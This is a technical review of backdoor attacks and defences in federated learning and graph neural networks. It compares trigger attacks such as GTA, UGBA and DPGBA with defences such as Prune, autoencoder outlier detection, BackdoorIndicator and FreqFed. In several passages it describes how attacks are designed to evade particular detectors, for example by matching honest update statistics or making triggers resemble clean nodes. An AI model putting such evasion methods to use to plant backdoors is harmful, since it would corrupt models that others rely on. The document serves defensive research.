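# Detecting and removing backdoors in federated learning and graph neural networks: frequency-domain and explanation-based defences

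## Federated learning, graph neural networks and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model acquires during training. The model answers normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an answer chosen by an attacker. The survey *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a road-sign classifier that reads signs correctly but labels any sign with a small yellow square in its corner as a speed limit. Ordinary testing misses this backdoor because the test images contain no yellow squares.

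Backdoors are especially hard to find in federated learning and graph neural networks. In federated learning, many parties train one model together, and the party that assembles the model never receives the training data. Graph neural networks take networks of connected items as input, such as molecules or payment records, and the trigger can be a few nodes or edges that nobody would notice by eye. In both settings, defence is harder when the trigger resembles normal data (an in-distribution trigger) than when it stands out (an out-of-distribution trigger).

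### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for data that people would rather keep on their phones, such as photos and typed messages. Each participant, or client, keeps its own dataset, and a central server coordinates the training. At the start of a round the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of weights $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own data for a few passes and arrives at slightly different weights, $w_{t+1}^k$. The client sends these back, and the server takes a weighted average:

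$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of chosen clients, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over the chosen clients. A client's update is the change it makes to the weights, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Averaging the models is equivalent to adding the averaged updates to the old model. For example, if a weight is 0.50, and a client with 100 examples returns 0.70 while a client with 300 examples returns 0.46, the new weight is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.46 = 0.52.

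The server cannot count each client's examples, so it has to trust the $n_k$ that the client reports. For that reason *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight, so a malicious client gains nothing by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

McMahan and colleagues also observed that federated data is not independent and identically distributed (IID), which causes defenders more trouble than any other property of the data. Assigning training examples to clients at random would make the data IID, because each client would hold a small, representative sample of the whole. But a real client, such as a phone, holds what its owner photographs and types. On such non-IID data, a client's local training objective can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the global one, and honest clients' updates point in different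 directions.

### Message passing on a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each node can carry features, such as the type of an atom or the words in a paper. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing networks for graphs followed one scheme, which they named message passing. Every node $v$ holds a vector $h_v$, initially its features. In each step it collects messages from its neighbours $N(v)$ and updates itself:

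$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv})\Big)$$

The function $M$ computes the message from a neighbour $u$, where $e_{uv}$ denotes the features of the edge between the two nodes. The function $U$ combines the sum of the messages with the node's old vector. Training determines both functions, which can differ from step to step.

In a graph neural network, a node can influence another node it shares no edge with. Take three nodes in a row, A–B–C, with the values 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that in each layer every node adds its neighbours' values to its own. After one layer A holds 1 + 2 = 3, B holds 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 and C holds 3 + 2 = 5. After a second layer A holds 3 + 6 = 9. If C starts at 10 instead of 3, A still holds 3 after one layer, but B holds 13, so A holds 16 after the second. Yang, Li and Li (2024) point out in their survey, *Graph Neural Backdoor*, that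 in a network with K layers a node influences others at most K hops away, and that a trigger has the same reach.

How the network uses the final vectors depends on the task. In node classification, it predicts a label for each node of one large graph. The Cora dataset, an example in *Graph Signal Processing* (2020), has 2,708 machine-learning papers as nodes and citations as edges, and the task is to sort the papers into seven subject classes. In graph classification, the network predicts one label for each of many separate graphs. A readout function first combines all the node vectors, for instance by adding them, and the result must not depend on the order of the nodes. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) used 658 such graphs from Bitcoin. Each contained a transaction and the transactions that exchanged money with it, and was labelled licit or illicit.

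### Measuring a backdoor

Write $x$ for an input with true label $y$, $\Delta$ for the trigger, and $y_t$ for the target class, meaning the label the attacker wants. Yang and colleagues then define a backdoored graph network by two equations:

$$\mathrm{GNN}(x + \Delta) = y_t, \qquad \mathrm{GNN}(x) = y$$

*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes backdoors in node classification, where the attacker attaches the trigger to a node and nodes without it keep their normal predictions. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on graph classification, the trigger is a small subgraph inside the larger graph. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They give some fraction of the examples both the trigger and the target label, and the model learns to associate the two during ordinary training.

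Each equation has its own metric. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A defence has to lower the attack success rate without lowering clean accuracy much, because ruining the model would also remove the backdoor. The names vary between papers, and "backdoor accuracy" has two meanings. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, some papers use it for the attack success rate, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the backdoored model's accuracy on clean graphs. "Main task accuracy" is another name for clean accuracy.

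A success rate above zero does not prove that a backdoor exists. Suppose a model with no backdoor sorts papers into seven classes, is right 80% of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly. The test set has 100 papers from each class. Someone adds a trigger that has no effect on the model to all 700 papers and counts how many are classified as the target class. Of the 100 papers that belong to that class, the model classifies 80 correctly. It misclassifies 120 of the other 600, and since those mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong classes, 20 of them land in the target class. The measured success rate is therefore 100 out of 700, or 14.3%, the same as random guessing would average.

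Zhang and colleagues leave out test graphs that already belong to the target class. Under that rule, the model above scores 20 out of 600, or 3.3%, but random guessing still scores about 14%, and a trigger that garbles the input enough to make a model's predictions random will push its score towards that figure. A defence that brings the success rate down to 14% on a seven-class problem may therefore have removed the backdoor completely. Checking this requires the counting rule and a clean model's score on the same inputs.

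On real data these baselines can be high. Zhang and colleagues found that a clean network put 40% of the illicit Bitcoin graphs in the target class when no trigger was present. With only two classes, every mistake on these graphs counts as a success for the attacker. Adding the trigger to the test graphs raised the clean network's figure to 51%, and the backdoored network reached 78%, so the poisoned training accounts for 27 points of that 78. On a Twitter dataset of fake and genuine users, the corresponding figures were 19%, 24% and 82%, so most of the effect there comes from the backdoor. In image experiments, Dao and colleagues found that triggers optimised against the current model reached success rates of up to 60% before any poisoning had begun.

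### What each defender can see

The federated server holds the global model and receives every client's update. According to *Coward*, a detection method from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), the server can inspect all the uploaded models and even alter the global model before sending it out, but it has no data from the clients' own distributions. Some defences assume that the server also has a small clean dataset, but Dao and colleagues object that this contradicts the privacy guarantee federated learning was meant to provide. Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic methods, hides individual updates from the server, so defences that need to read them one by one cannot be used with it.

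By contrast, someone who trains a single graph model on a collected dataset can inspect every graph and label, but nothing marks the false labels. In crowdsourced data, for example, a fake account labelled "genuine" sits among thousands of correctly labelled accounts. Some attacks don't use false labels at all. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) describes clean-label attacks, which put the trigger only into examples that already belong to the target class.

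Defences have split along the same line. A server can only compare updates, so federated defences examine their size and direction, or their frequency content, as *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues) does. A defender with access to the graphs can use explanation methods, which try to identify the part of a graph that drives a prediction. Federated graph learning, where each client trains a graph network on its own graphs, falls awkwardly between the two, because the trigger is in the graphs but the server has only the updates. *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of banks that cannot share customers' transactions and drug companies that will not share molecules.

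### Why honest clients look suspicious

Most federated filters rest on the assumption that a client that also trains a backdoor will send an update unlike the others. Li and colleagues tested this assumption in *Coward*. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients, one of them malicious, and ten random clients took part in each round. They drew each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.3, which gives a strong skew (the lower the α, the more the clients differ).

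The malicious client's updates were slightly smaller than most, and their direction was unremarkable. The outliers were honest clients with large, lopsided datasets, and the filters misjudged clients more often when their updates were larger and more variable. This is because a client whose photos are nearly all of trucks has to change the model a lot to fit them, whereas a malicious client with an average dataset does mostly ordinary training and adds one extra association.

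Later comparisons show how much this weakens defences. *MARS* (2025) tested FLAME, a defence that clusters updates and discards outliers, and gave it an overall score where higher is better. FLAME scored 86% against one attack on near-IID data, but only about 30% on non-IID data. Another detector, FLDetector, by contrast, did worse on the IID data. Dao and colleagues, with α at 0.5, measured precision, the share of rejected updates that were malicious. FLAME's precision was 4.1% against a simple fixed trigger. Every round measured had at least one malicious client among the ten, so rejecting clients at random would have been right at least 10% of the time.

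Newer defences still have this problem. FedMAST, the method in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), held attack success to about 2% at three levels of skew and kept clean accuracy above 95%, but it also rejected 24–29% of honest updates. Most of those errors affected the same few clients. The five worst-affected shares of the data had a combined false positive rate of 82–93%, so the model learned almost nothing from them. An average accuracy of 95% can hide this failure, which affects people whose data is unusual.

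Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) note in *FedSurrogate* that wrongly excluding honest clients lowers accuracy even when the filter catches every attacker. Their method re-examines suspected clients to reinstate honest ones, and replaces each confirmed malicious update with a scaled-down copy of a similar honest client's update. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, recommends filtering more cautiously on non-IID data and also limiting the updates. That seems sensible, though a cautious filter also lets more attackers through.

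### The honest majority

Plain averaging offers no protection against a malicious client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious client who knows the other updates can force the average to any value. If two honest clients send 1 and 2 and the attacker wants an average of 10, the attacker sends 27. Their alternative, Krum, adds up each update's squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the maximum number of malicious ones, and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so ten clients can include three attackers and five clients can include one.

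Without trusted data, a server can hardly avoid assuming that most clients are honest. It can judge normal behaviour only by what most clients send, so if attackers are the majority, its filter will throw out the honest clients. FreqFed, which keeps the largest cluster of updates, assumes that attackers control fewer than half the clients.

The assumption of an honest majority can fail in practice because it has to hold among the clients in each round. A server that draws ten clients at random from 100, of whom 30 are malicious, will get five or more malicious ones in about one round in seven. In a consortium of five banks, three malicious members make a majority, and Xu and colleagues included this case in their experiments. Krum's proof also assumes that honest updates are identically distributed, with a spread that is small compared with the true gradient. Non-IID data breaks this condition,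 so the updates from an honest majority may not form a recognisable group.

### Clients, samples and models

Backdoor defences do three different jobs, and results on one are weak evidence about the others. Detecting a bad client means deciding which updates to leave out of the average, and wrongly excluding an honest client discards its entire contribution. Detecting a poisoned sample means deciding which individual graphs or images carry a trigger. Wrongly flagging a clean sample loses only that example, and a trainer who finds the poisoned graphs can delete them and train again. Purification removes a backdoor from a model or its training data. If the model already has the backdoor, this can mean pruning some of its neurons or training it further on clean examples, then comparing the attack success rate and clean accuracy before and after.

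A federated server has no samples to inspect. It also struggles to purify a model, since pruning and further training usually need clean data of the right kind, as Li and colleagues note in *Coward*. Client detection is therefore the main defence, but even very good detection can fail to stop an attack. In tests by Dao and colleagues, the detector BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.3% of the malicious updates from IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger, yet the attack success rate was still 100%. This is probably because such a trigger exploits features the model has already learned from honest clients' data, so it depends little on the rejected updates.

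## In-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers

Whether a trigger stands out depends on what the defender compares it with. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DMGNN*, a method that looks for triggers with counterfactual explanations, give the plain definition. An out-of-distribution (OOD) trigger has features notably different from those of clean samples, and an in-distribution (ID) trigger has features nearly identical to them. That leaves open how near is near enough. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, answer with a test. They train an outlier detector $f_o$ on the poisoned graph and count a trigger $g$ as in-distribution if

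$$f_o(g) < \tau$$

where $f_o(g)$ is the trigger's anomaly score and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen for each dataset. On this definition no trigger is in-distribution by itself. It can pass one detector and fail another, and a looser threshold turns OOD triggers into ID ones. Four attacks on graph networks, known as SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, show how much the choice of detector matters.

### Random and fitted triggers

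SBA is the random-subgraph attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for graph classification. The attacker sets the trigger's size (its number of nodes) and density (the share of node pairs joined by an edge). Four nodes make six pairs, so a four-node trigger with three edges has a density of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues drew the edges at random because a defender could easily find a fully connected trigger by searching the data for complete subgraphs.

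Later papers adapted SBA to node classification, where the trigger nodes also need features. SBA-Samp copies features from real nodes at random, and SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the real nodes' mean and variance. Both methods produce ordinary-looking nodes, but the attacks are weak. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues tested them on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers in 40 classes. SBA-Gen's attack success rate was 0.08% with triggers on 80 training nodes and 54.3% with triggers on 800.

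GTA fits a separate trigger to each target node. According to *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), it optimises those triggers only for attack success. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes GTA as an attack on pretrained models, but the comparisons below use it to poison training data. In the OGB-arxiv test, GTA reached 37.4% with 80 poisoned nodes and 82.7% with 800.

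GTA's objective does not penalise unusual features, which help the attack. Zhang and Dai argue that a model links an outlier to the target class more easily than it links a trigger that resembles thousands of clean nodes. An attacker who optimises only for attack success therefore tends to produce OOD triggers.

### Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes

Many graphs are homophilous, meaning that edges tend to join similar nodes. Papers, for instance, mostly cite papers that use similar words. GTA's triggers break this pattern, and Dai and colleagues built a defence called Prune on that fact. For every edge, Prune computes the cosine similarity of the feature vectors at its two ends,

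$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

and deletes the edges that score below a threshold. Dai and colleagues set the threshold to remove about 10% of edges. That put it near 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on Pubmed (another citation network), 0.4 on Flickr (a network of images) and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv.

Cutting off a trigger still leaves the poisoned node in the training set with its false label. A stricter version, Prune+LD, therefore also discards the labels of all nodes at the ends of deleted edges, including unpoisoned ones.

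Prune can remove a GTA-like trigger but miss a UGBA-like one, as a small example shows. Suppose each node has three features and the target node's are (1, 1, 0). A GTA-like trigger node has (0, 1, 9). The dot product of the two vectors is 1 and their lengths are 1.41 and 9.06, so their cosine similarity is 1 / 12.8 = 0.08. This is below Cora's threshold of 0.1, so Prune cuts the edge and the trigger no longer reaches the target. A UGBA-like trigger node has (10, 8, 0). Its dot product with the target is 18 and its length is 12.8, so the similarity is 18 / 18.1 = 0.99 and Prune keeps the edge. Prune also cuts off a legitimate neighbour with features (0, 0, 1), because it shares no non-zero features with the target and their similarity is 0.

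Dai and colleagues themselves designed UGBA to get past Prune. It aims to give every edge it adds, whether inside the trigger or between trigger and target, a cosine similarity of at least a threshold $T$. UGBA also chooses which nodes to poison instead of picking them at random, so it needs to poison fewer.

On OGB-arxiv with 160 poisoned nodes, Prune reduced GTA's average success rate across three network architectures from 75.0% to 0.01%. It reduced UGBA's only from 96.6% to 93.1%, and Prune+LD reduced it only to 91.0%. On Cora, Prune reduced GTA's success rate from 90.3% to 17.6%, not far above chance, but UGBA's rose slightly from 97.0% to 98.9%, perhaps because Prune had removed clean neighbours whose messages diluted the trigger's.

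SBA-Gen, the cruder attack, sometimes survived pruning better than GTA. With 2,400 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, its success rate was 31.2% after Prune and 15.3% after Prune+LD, compared with 1.4% and 0.04% for GTA. SBA-Gen draws its features from around the real average, so they are presumably similar enough to many target nodes to escape pruning.

In Dai and colleagues' own tests on unpoisoned graphs, Prune lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 79.7% on Cora and from 65.5% to 62.2% on OGB-arxiv, but did not lower it on Pubmed. The first two drops are larger than their description of the effect as negligible suggests. A higher threshold would not solve the problem either. On OGB-arxiv, the similarities of UGBA's edges overlap with those of clean edges, so a threshold high enough to remove the triggers would also remove many clean edges.

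### Deleting nodes that an autoencoder cannot rebuild

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the trigger node (10, 8, 0) scores as very similar to its target even though it is nine times as long. Cora's features are zeros and ones that mark which words a paper contains, so anyone who checked would notice a value of 10. Zhang and Dai found that UGBA produces triggers with unusually large features. When they projected Pubmed's node features onto two dimensions, the triggers from both GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean nodes.

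They then tested a defence based on DOMINANT, a graph autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and tries to rebuild the input from it. DOMINANT does this for each node's features and connections. The defence has five steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the poisoned graph, without using any labels.
2. Measure each node's reconstruction error, counting both features and edges.
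3. Set $\tau$ so that 3% of the nodes lie above it, and delete those nodes.
4. Train the classifier on the remaining graph.
5. At test time, keep the autoencoder and $\tau$ fixed, and delete any node whose error exceeds $\tau$, including nodes in newly attached triggers.

The autoencoder learns to reconstruct common patterns, so it reconstructs rare ones badly. Step 3 deletes a fixed share of nodes, so the defence removes legitimate nodes even from a clean graph. Pubmed's training graph had about 15,800 nodes, and the attacker added 40 triggers of up to three nodes each. The defence deleted three per cent of the total, or about 477 nodes. At most 120 of these belonged to triggers, so it deleted more than 350 legitimate nodes, but clean accuracy barely changed.

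After outlier detection, GTA and UGBA both fell to 0.00% on all four datasets. Even a model without a backdoor normally puts a few nodes in the target class by mistake, so the evaluation probably counted every deleted trigger as a failed attack, whatever label the model then gave the node. If so, Prune, which left GTA at 17.6% on Cora, may have been nearly as complete a defence there as outlier detection.

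Zhang and Dai designed DPGBA to evade their own detector. It makes trigger nodes resemble the middle of the clean data rather than its natural outliers, and their reconstruction errors are close to the clean average. After outlier detection, DPGBA still succeeded on 93.9% of target nodes in Cora, 91.8% in Pubmed and 94.8% in Flickr. Its success rate was at least 90.9% against six graph outlier detectors on four datasets.

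A model memorises a trigger less readily when it resembles ordinary data. Zhang and Dai found that a stronger in-distribution constraint lowered the attack's success rate when there was no defence. DPGBA compensates by making the trigger dominate the target node's internal representation. A defender can look for that dominance even when the trigger's features look normal.

### Distribution of what?

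The table shows attack success rates on Cora with ten poisoned nodes. The Prune figures for the first three attacks come from Dai and colleagues, and all other figures come from Zhang and Dai.

| Attack | Property it controls | No defence | Prune | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Gen | Size and density, with random features near the real average | 45.3% | 19.6% | 44.1% |
| GTA | Attack success only | 91.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
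| UGBA | Similarity to the node it attaches to | 95.1% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA | Resemblance to typical clean nodes | 96.7% | 91.8% | 93.9% |

SBA-Gen gets past outlier detection but not Prune, while the reverse is true of UGBA. Prune compares a node with its neighbour, whereas the autoencoder used for outlier detection compares it with the whole graph. A trigger node can be normal for the graph but still differ from its neighbour, just as a typical chemistry paper would look odd in the references of a paper on medieval law.

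DPGBA appears to pass both tests, but it is unclear whether a single set of triggers passed both. For the Prune test, Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity constraint to their attack. The outlier-detection results they report beside the Prune results match those from their main experiment, whose description does not mention that constraint.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) retested both defences on six datasets in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*. Although they used more triggers than Dai and colleagues, their Prune figures for GTA and UGBA on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv match the earlier ones to the second decimal place, so those figures add little independent support. The results for Citeseer and Physics, which the earlier papers did not use, are more useful. On these two datasets, UGBA's success rate was 95–98% after Prune and under 0.1% after outlier detection, while DPGBA's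 stayed above 94% after either defence.

A different detector can still expose DPGBA's triggers, even though they are in-distribution for an autoencoder. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) examined ten three-node DPGBA triggers on Cora and could distinguish them from normal nodes in two ways. The first was masked reconstruction, which hides part of the input and predicts it from the rest, and so picks up unusual correlations inside a trigger. The second was influence, as trigger nodes had a disproportionate effect on the prediction for their target. The paper offers a proof that any non-trivial attack must be detectable in at least one of these ways.

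Prune and outlier detection were not designed for every kind of trigger. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) points out that both defences rely on structural irregularities, whereas some attacks hide the trigger in a node's existing features and leave the edges unchanged. Other triggers may be detectable because they are too similar to their surroundings.

### When the trigger is good evidence

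A trigger can change a model's predictions even if it was absent from the training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed all of DPGBA's triggers from the training data, trained a two-layer graph network on the clean data, and attached triggers to the test nodes. On Cora, the model assigned 34.72% of those nodes to the target class, compared with 14.29% by chance. On OGB-arxiv, the figures were 5.4% and 2.5%.

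They attribute this to the trigger's resemblance to the neighbours of target-class nodes. A graph network is supposed to learn from neighbours. If a paper's references now include three that are typical of work on neural networks, the paper probably does have something to do with neural networks. Suppose such a group of neighbours is twelve times as common around papers in the target class as around other papers. With seven equally likely classes, the odds of the target class start at 1 to 6 and should rise to 12 to 6, a probability of 67%. A model that changes its answer is therefore responding correctly to forged evidence, as any competent model would.

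Although this behaviour is not a backdoor, poisoning still accounted for most of the triggers' success in these experiments. In the same paper, DPGBA triggers worked on a model trained on the poisoned data in 97.72% of cases on Cora and 95.63% on OGB-arxiv, which is 63 and 90 percentage points more than on the clean model. The trigger's effect on a clean model is harder to determine, because that model's score is compared with chance and not with its score on the same nodes without triggers.

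If the attack already succeeds 34.72% of the time against a clean model on Cora, deleting every poisoned node will not bring the success rate to zero. A defence that reaches zero has also trained the model to discount evidence that is normally good. Zhang, Lin and colleagues' own method does this deliberately, by lowering the model's confidence in the target class for suspected poisoned nodes. This risks misclassifying clean nodes of that class whose neighbours closely resemble the trigger. Overall clean accuracy could hide such errors, especially when there are many classes, so accuracy on the target class is worth checking separately.

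In the extreme case, an attacker's nodes have exactly the same distribution as the clean neighbours of target-class nodes, so a detector that examines only a node's neighbours cannot do better than chance. A detector could also check whether the neighbours conflict with the target node's own features, but in a citation graph, a legitimate paper that draws on two fields has the same conflict.

### OOD data as a probe in federated learning

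Research on federated learning also uses the term "out-of-distribution", but often for data that the defender supplies. In *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), the server briefly trains the global model on images from outside the clients' task before sending it out. If the clients classify photographs, these could be handwritten characters with arbitrary labels. Li and Dai had found that planting a second backdoor with the same target class helps preserve the first. A malicious client's training should therefore preserve what the model learned from the server's images, while honest training tends to erase it. The server tests each returned model on these images and rejects those that score above a threshold. The method does not assume that the attacker's trigger is either conspicuous or inconspicuous.

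Li and Dai also write that all backdoor samples are OOD, by which they mean OOD relative to clean samples of the target class. For example, a photograph of a truck with a faint trigger and the label "bird" may look like any other photograph of a truck, but it is very different from typical photographs of birds. Their claim is compatible with DPGBA's triggers, which are in-distribution relative to clean nodes in general.

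Probing with OOD data has its own weakness, because neural networks often give unfamiliar images an arbitrary label with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10 with handwritten characters as the probe. Some honest clients' models came close to or exceeded the 95% detection threshold for certain classes, even when the server had not planted its task. Planting it made this bias stronger and less stable from round to round. Their alternative, *Coward*, also uses OOD images but reverses the test. The server plants a watermark that a new backdoor with a different target class tends to erase, then suspects clients whose models have lost the watermark. Against a simple attack by a single client, *Coward* caught more than 95% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 10.5% of honest ones at every level of skew tested.

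Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, use the terms in yet another way. They call a backdoor in-distribution if the attacker adds the trigger to the task's own data, for example by putting a conspicuous patch on a stop sign. In their out-of-distribution attack, the trigger is an entire unrelated image, such as a handwritten digit shown to a model that classifies photographs.

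That trigger looks nothing like the task data, and at first FLAME and Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, detected the malicious updates effectively. But when the malicious clients also kept their updates close in size and direction to honest ones, the attack success rate was nearly 100% against both defences. A server that sees only updates has to judge them by their distribution, and an attacker can match the distribution of honest updates even with a conspicuous trigger.

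## Finding poisoned model updates with the cosine transform

Most federated filters measure the size and direction of client updates, so an attacker who matches those of honest updates can evade them. FreqFed (Fereidooni et al., 2024) instead treats a client's weights as a signal, uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to split it into low- and high-frequency components, and compares clients using only the low-frequency ones. In the original tests, it stopped almost every backdoor, including those in graph networks. It did much worse when other groups tested it, and there are reasons to doubt that frequency explains either result.

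### The discrete cosine transform

The DCT rewrites a list of $d$ numbers, $g_1$ to $g_d$, as a sum of $d$ cosine waves. The coefficient of wave $k$ is

$$G_k = s_k \sum_{m=1}^{d} g_m \cos\frac{k\pi\,(m - \tfrac12)}{d}, \qquad s_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}, \quad s_k = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}} \ \text{ for } k \ge 1$$

The wave for $k = 0$ is flat, so $G_0$ reflects the average of the list. The wave for $k = 1$ makes half a cycle over the length of the list, and each increase of 1 in $k$ adds another half cycle.

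For the list (1, 2, 3, 4), the flat wave gives $G_0$ = 0.5 × 10 = 5. For $k = 1$, the four cosines are 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so $G_1$ = 0.707 × (0.92 + 0.77 − 1.15 − 3.70) = −2.23. The same calculation gives $G_2$ = 0 and $G_3$ = −0.16. The two slowest waves therefore describe a steady ramp almost completely. The sum of the squares, known as the energy, is 30 for both the list and the coefficients (25 + 4.97 + 0 + 0.03).

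Network weights usually come in matrices. The two-dimensional DCT transforms every row and then every column of the result, so each coefficient has two indices, $i$ and $j$, and the coefficients for the slowest waves are in the top left corner.

### How FreqFed filters clients

FreqFed repeats the following steps in every round:

1. Each client sends its trained weights, and the server applies the two-dimensional DCT to them.
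2. From a coefficient matrix with side $N$, the server keeps only the entries with $i + j \le N/2$, which form a triangle in the low-frequency corner.
3. For every pair of clients, it computes the cosine distance between these shortened lists, which is one minus their cosine similarity.
4. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups the clients by distance.
5. The server averages the complete weights of the clients in the largest cluster and ignores the rest.

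For a 64 × 64 matrix, the triangle contains 561 of the 4,096 coefficients, or 13.7%. The share approaches one eighth as the matrix grows. The published algorithm starts from a square matrix, but most layers in real networks are not square, so anyone implementing it has to decide how to arrange the weights.

HDBSCAN finds regions where points lie close together. It does not need the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave isolated points unclustered. This makes it suitable when the number of attackers is unknown.

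Step 1 transforms the client's whole model and not just its update. All clients start the round from the same weights $w$, so their models remain nearly identical. If two clients make small changes $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$, the cosine distance between their models is approximately

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_a - \Delta_b \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

if we ignore any change along $w$ itself. The same holds inside the low-frequency corner. A cosine distance between the updates alone would depend only on their directions, but this one also depends on their size. An attacker who scales up an update to gain influence therefore becomes easier to spot.

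### The original results

Fereidooni and colleagues compared FreqFed with nine earlier defences on three tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, predicting the next word in Reddit posts, and recognising botnet traffic from internet-connected devices. A quarter of the clients were malicious, and these clients scaled up their updates while also training them to look normal.

The table gives the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy, in per cent, for some of these defences. Median takes the middle value of each weight, FoolsGold gives less influence to clients that resemble one another, and DeepSight clusters clients by several measures, including their models' responses to random inputs.

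| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 100 / 56.0 | 100 / 85.4 |
| Krum | 100 / 21.3 | 100 / 23.9 | 100 / 91.0 |
| Median | 0 / 22.1 | 0 / 45.1 | 100 / 89.6 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 0 / 77.6 | 0 / 95.7 |
| DeepSight | 0 / 22.6 | 0 / 83.9 | 0 / 96.5 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.5 | 0 / 85.6 | 0 / 96.1 |
| FreqFed | 0 / 22.6 | 0 / 86.5 | 0 / 96.5 |

Fereidooni and colleagues' own figures do not support their claim that FreqFed was the only defence effective on all three datasets. FoolsGold, DeepSight and FLAME also brought the backdoor to 0% on all three, and FLAME's clean accuracy was always within one percentage point of FreqFed's. FreqFed had a clearer advantage against attacks meant to ruin the model instead of planting a backdoor. When 49% of clients trained on false labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.1% with FreqFed and 65.4% with FLAME.

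They also ran six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 73–100% of triggered images. FreqFed reduced each attack's success rate to within half a percentage point of the rate for an unattacked model. The method also worked when each client held images from only one class, which is unexpected because such clients ought to send very different updates. Fereidooni and colleagues suggest that honest clients still train towards a shared objective, so their low-frequency coefficients move in similar directions.

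The graph experiments covered five types of network (GCN, GatedGCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and MoNet) on three datasets. PROTEINS and D&D are used to classify proteins as enzymes or non-enzymes, and NCI1 contains chemical compounds from lung cancer screening. In the experiments, 49% of clients were malicious, and each poisoned a quarter of its data. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 65% and 100%. With FreqFed, it was 0.0% in all fifteen combinations of network and dataset, and clean accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points lower than without an attack.

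The triggers in these experiments came from the distributed data-poisoning attack that Xu and colleagues studied in federated graph networks. Unlike DPGBA, that attack was not designed to produce in-distribution triggers. The results are good evidence that FreqFed can cope with a large minority of malicious clients, but they do not show how it handles triggers that match normal data.

It is puzzling that all fifteen clean models had an attack success rate of 0.0%. Each dataset has two classes, so a clean model's ordinary mistakes should put some triggered graphs in the target class, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin experiments. The clean GAT model on NCI1, for example, got 19.3% of its graphs wrong. Either all the relevant mistakes put target-class graphs in the other class, or Fereidooni and colleagues counted successes on graphs by a rule that they do not describe.

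### Attacks designed against FreqFed

In one adaptive test, the attacker added a training penalty for low-frequency coefficients that differed from those of a benign model. FreqFed still cut the attack success rate to 0%, even when the attacker knew the honest clients' models. But the penalty made up only 30% of the weight in training. An attacker who cared more about hiding would increase that weight and might accept a weaker backdoor.

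In another test, the attacker tried to confine the backdoor to the high frequencies by replacing the model's low-frequency coefficients with benign ones after each pass through the training data. The backdoor didn't work even without a defence, when the attack success rate was 0%. Fereidooni and colleagues still count the test as a success for FreqFed because the rate was also 0% with FreqFed in place.

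The FreqFed paper infers that an attacker cannot plant a backdoor without changing the low frequencies. A simpler explanation is that repeatedly overwriting part of a model disrupts whatever it has just learned. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the attack also reduced clean accuracy from 96.8% to 83.9% when there was no defence. The paper adds that the inverse DCT relies on approximations, which would disturb the low frequencies again, but the inverse of the transform given above is exact apart from rounding. FreqFed could not detect a backdoor whose low-frequency coefficients were benign, because it discards all the other coefficients.

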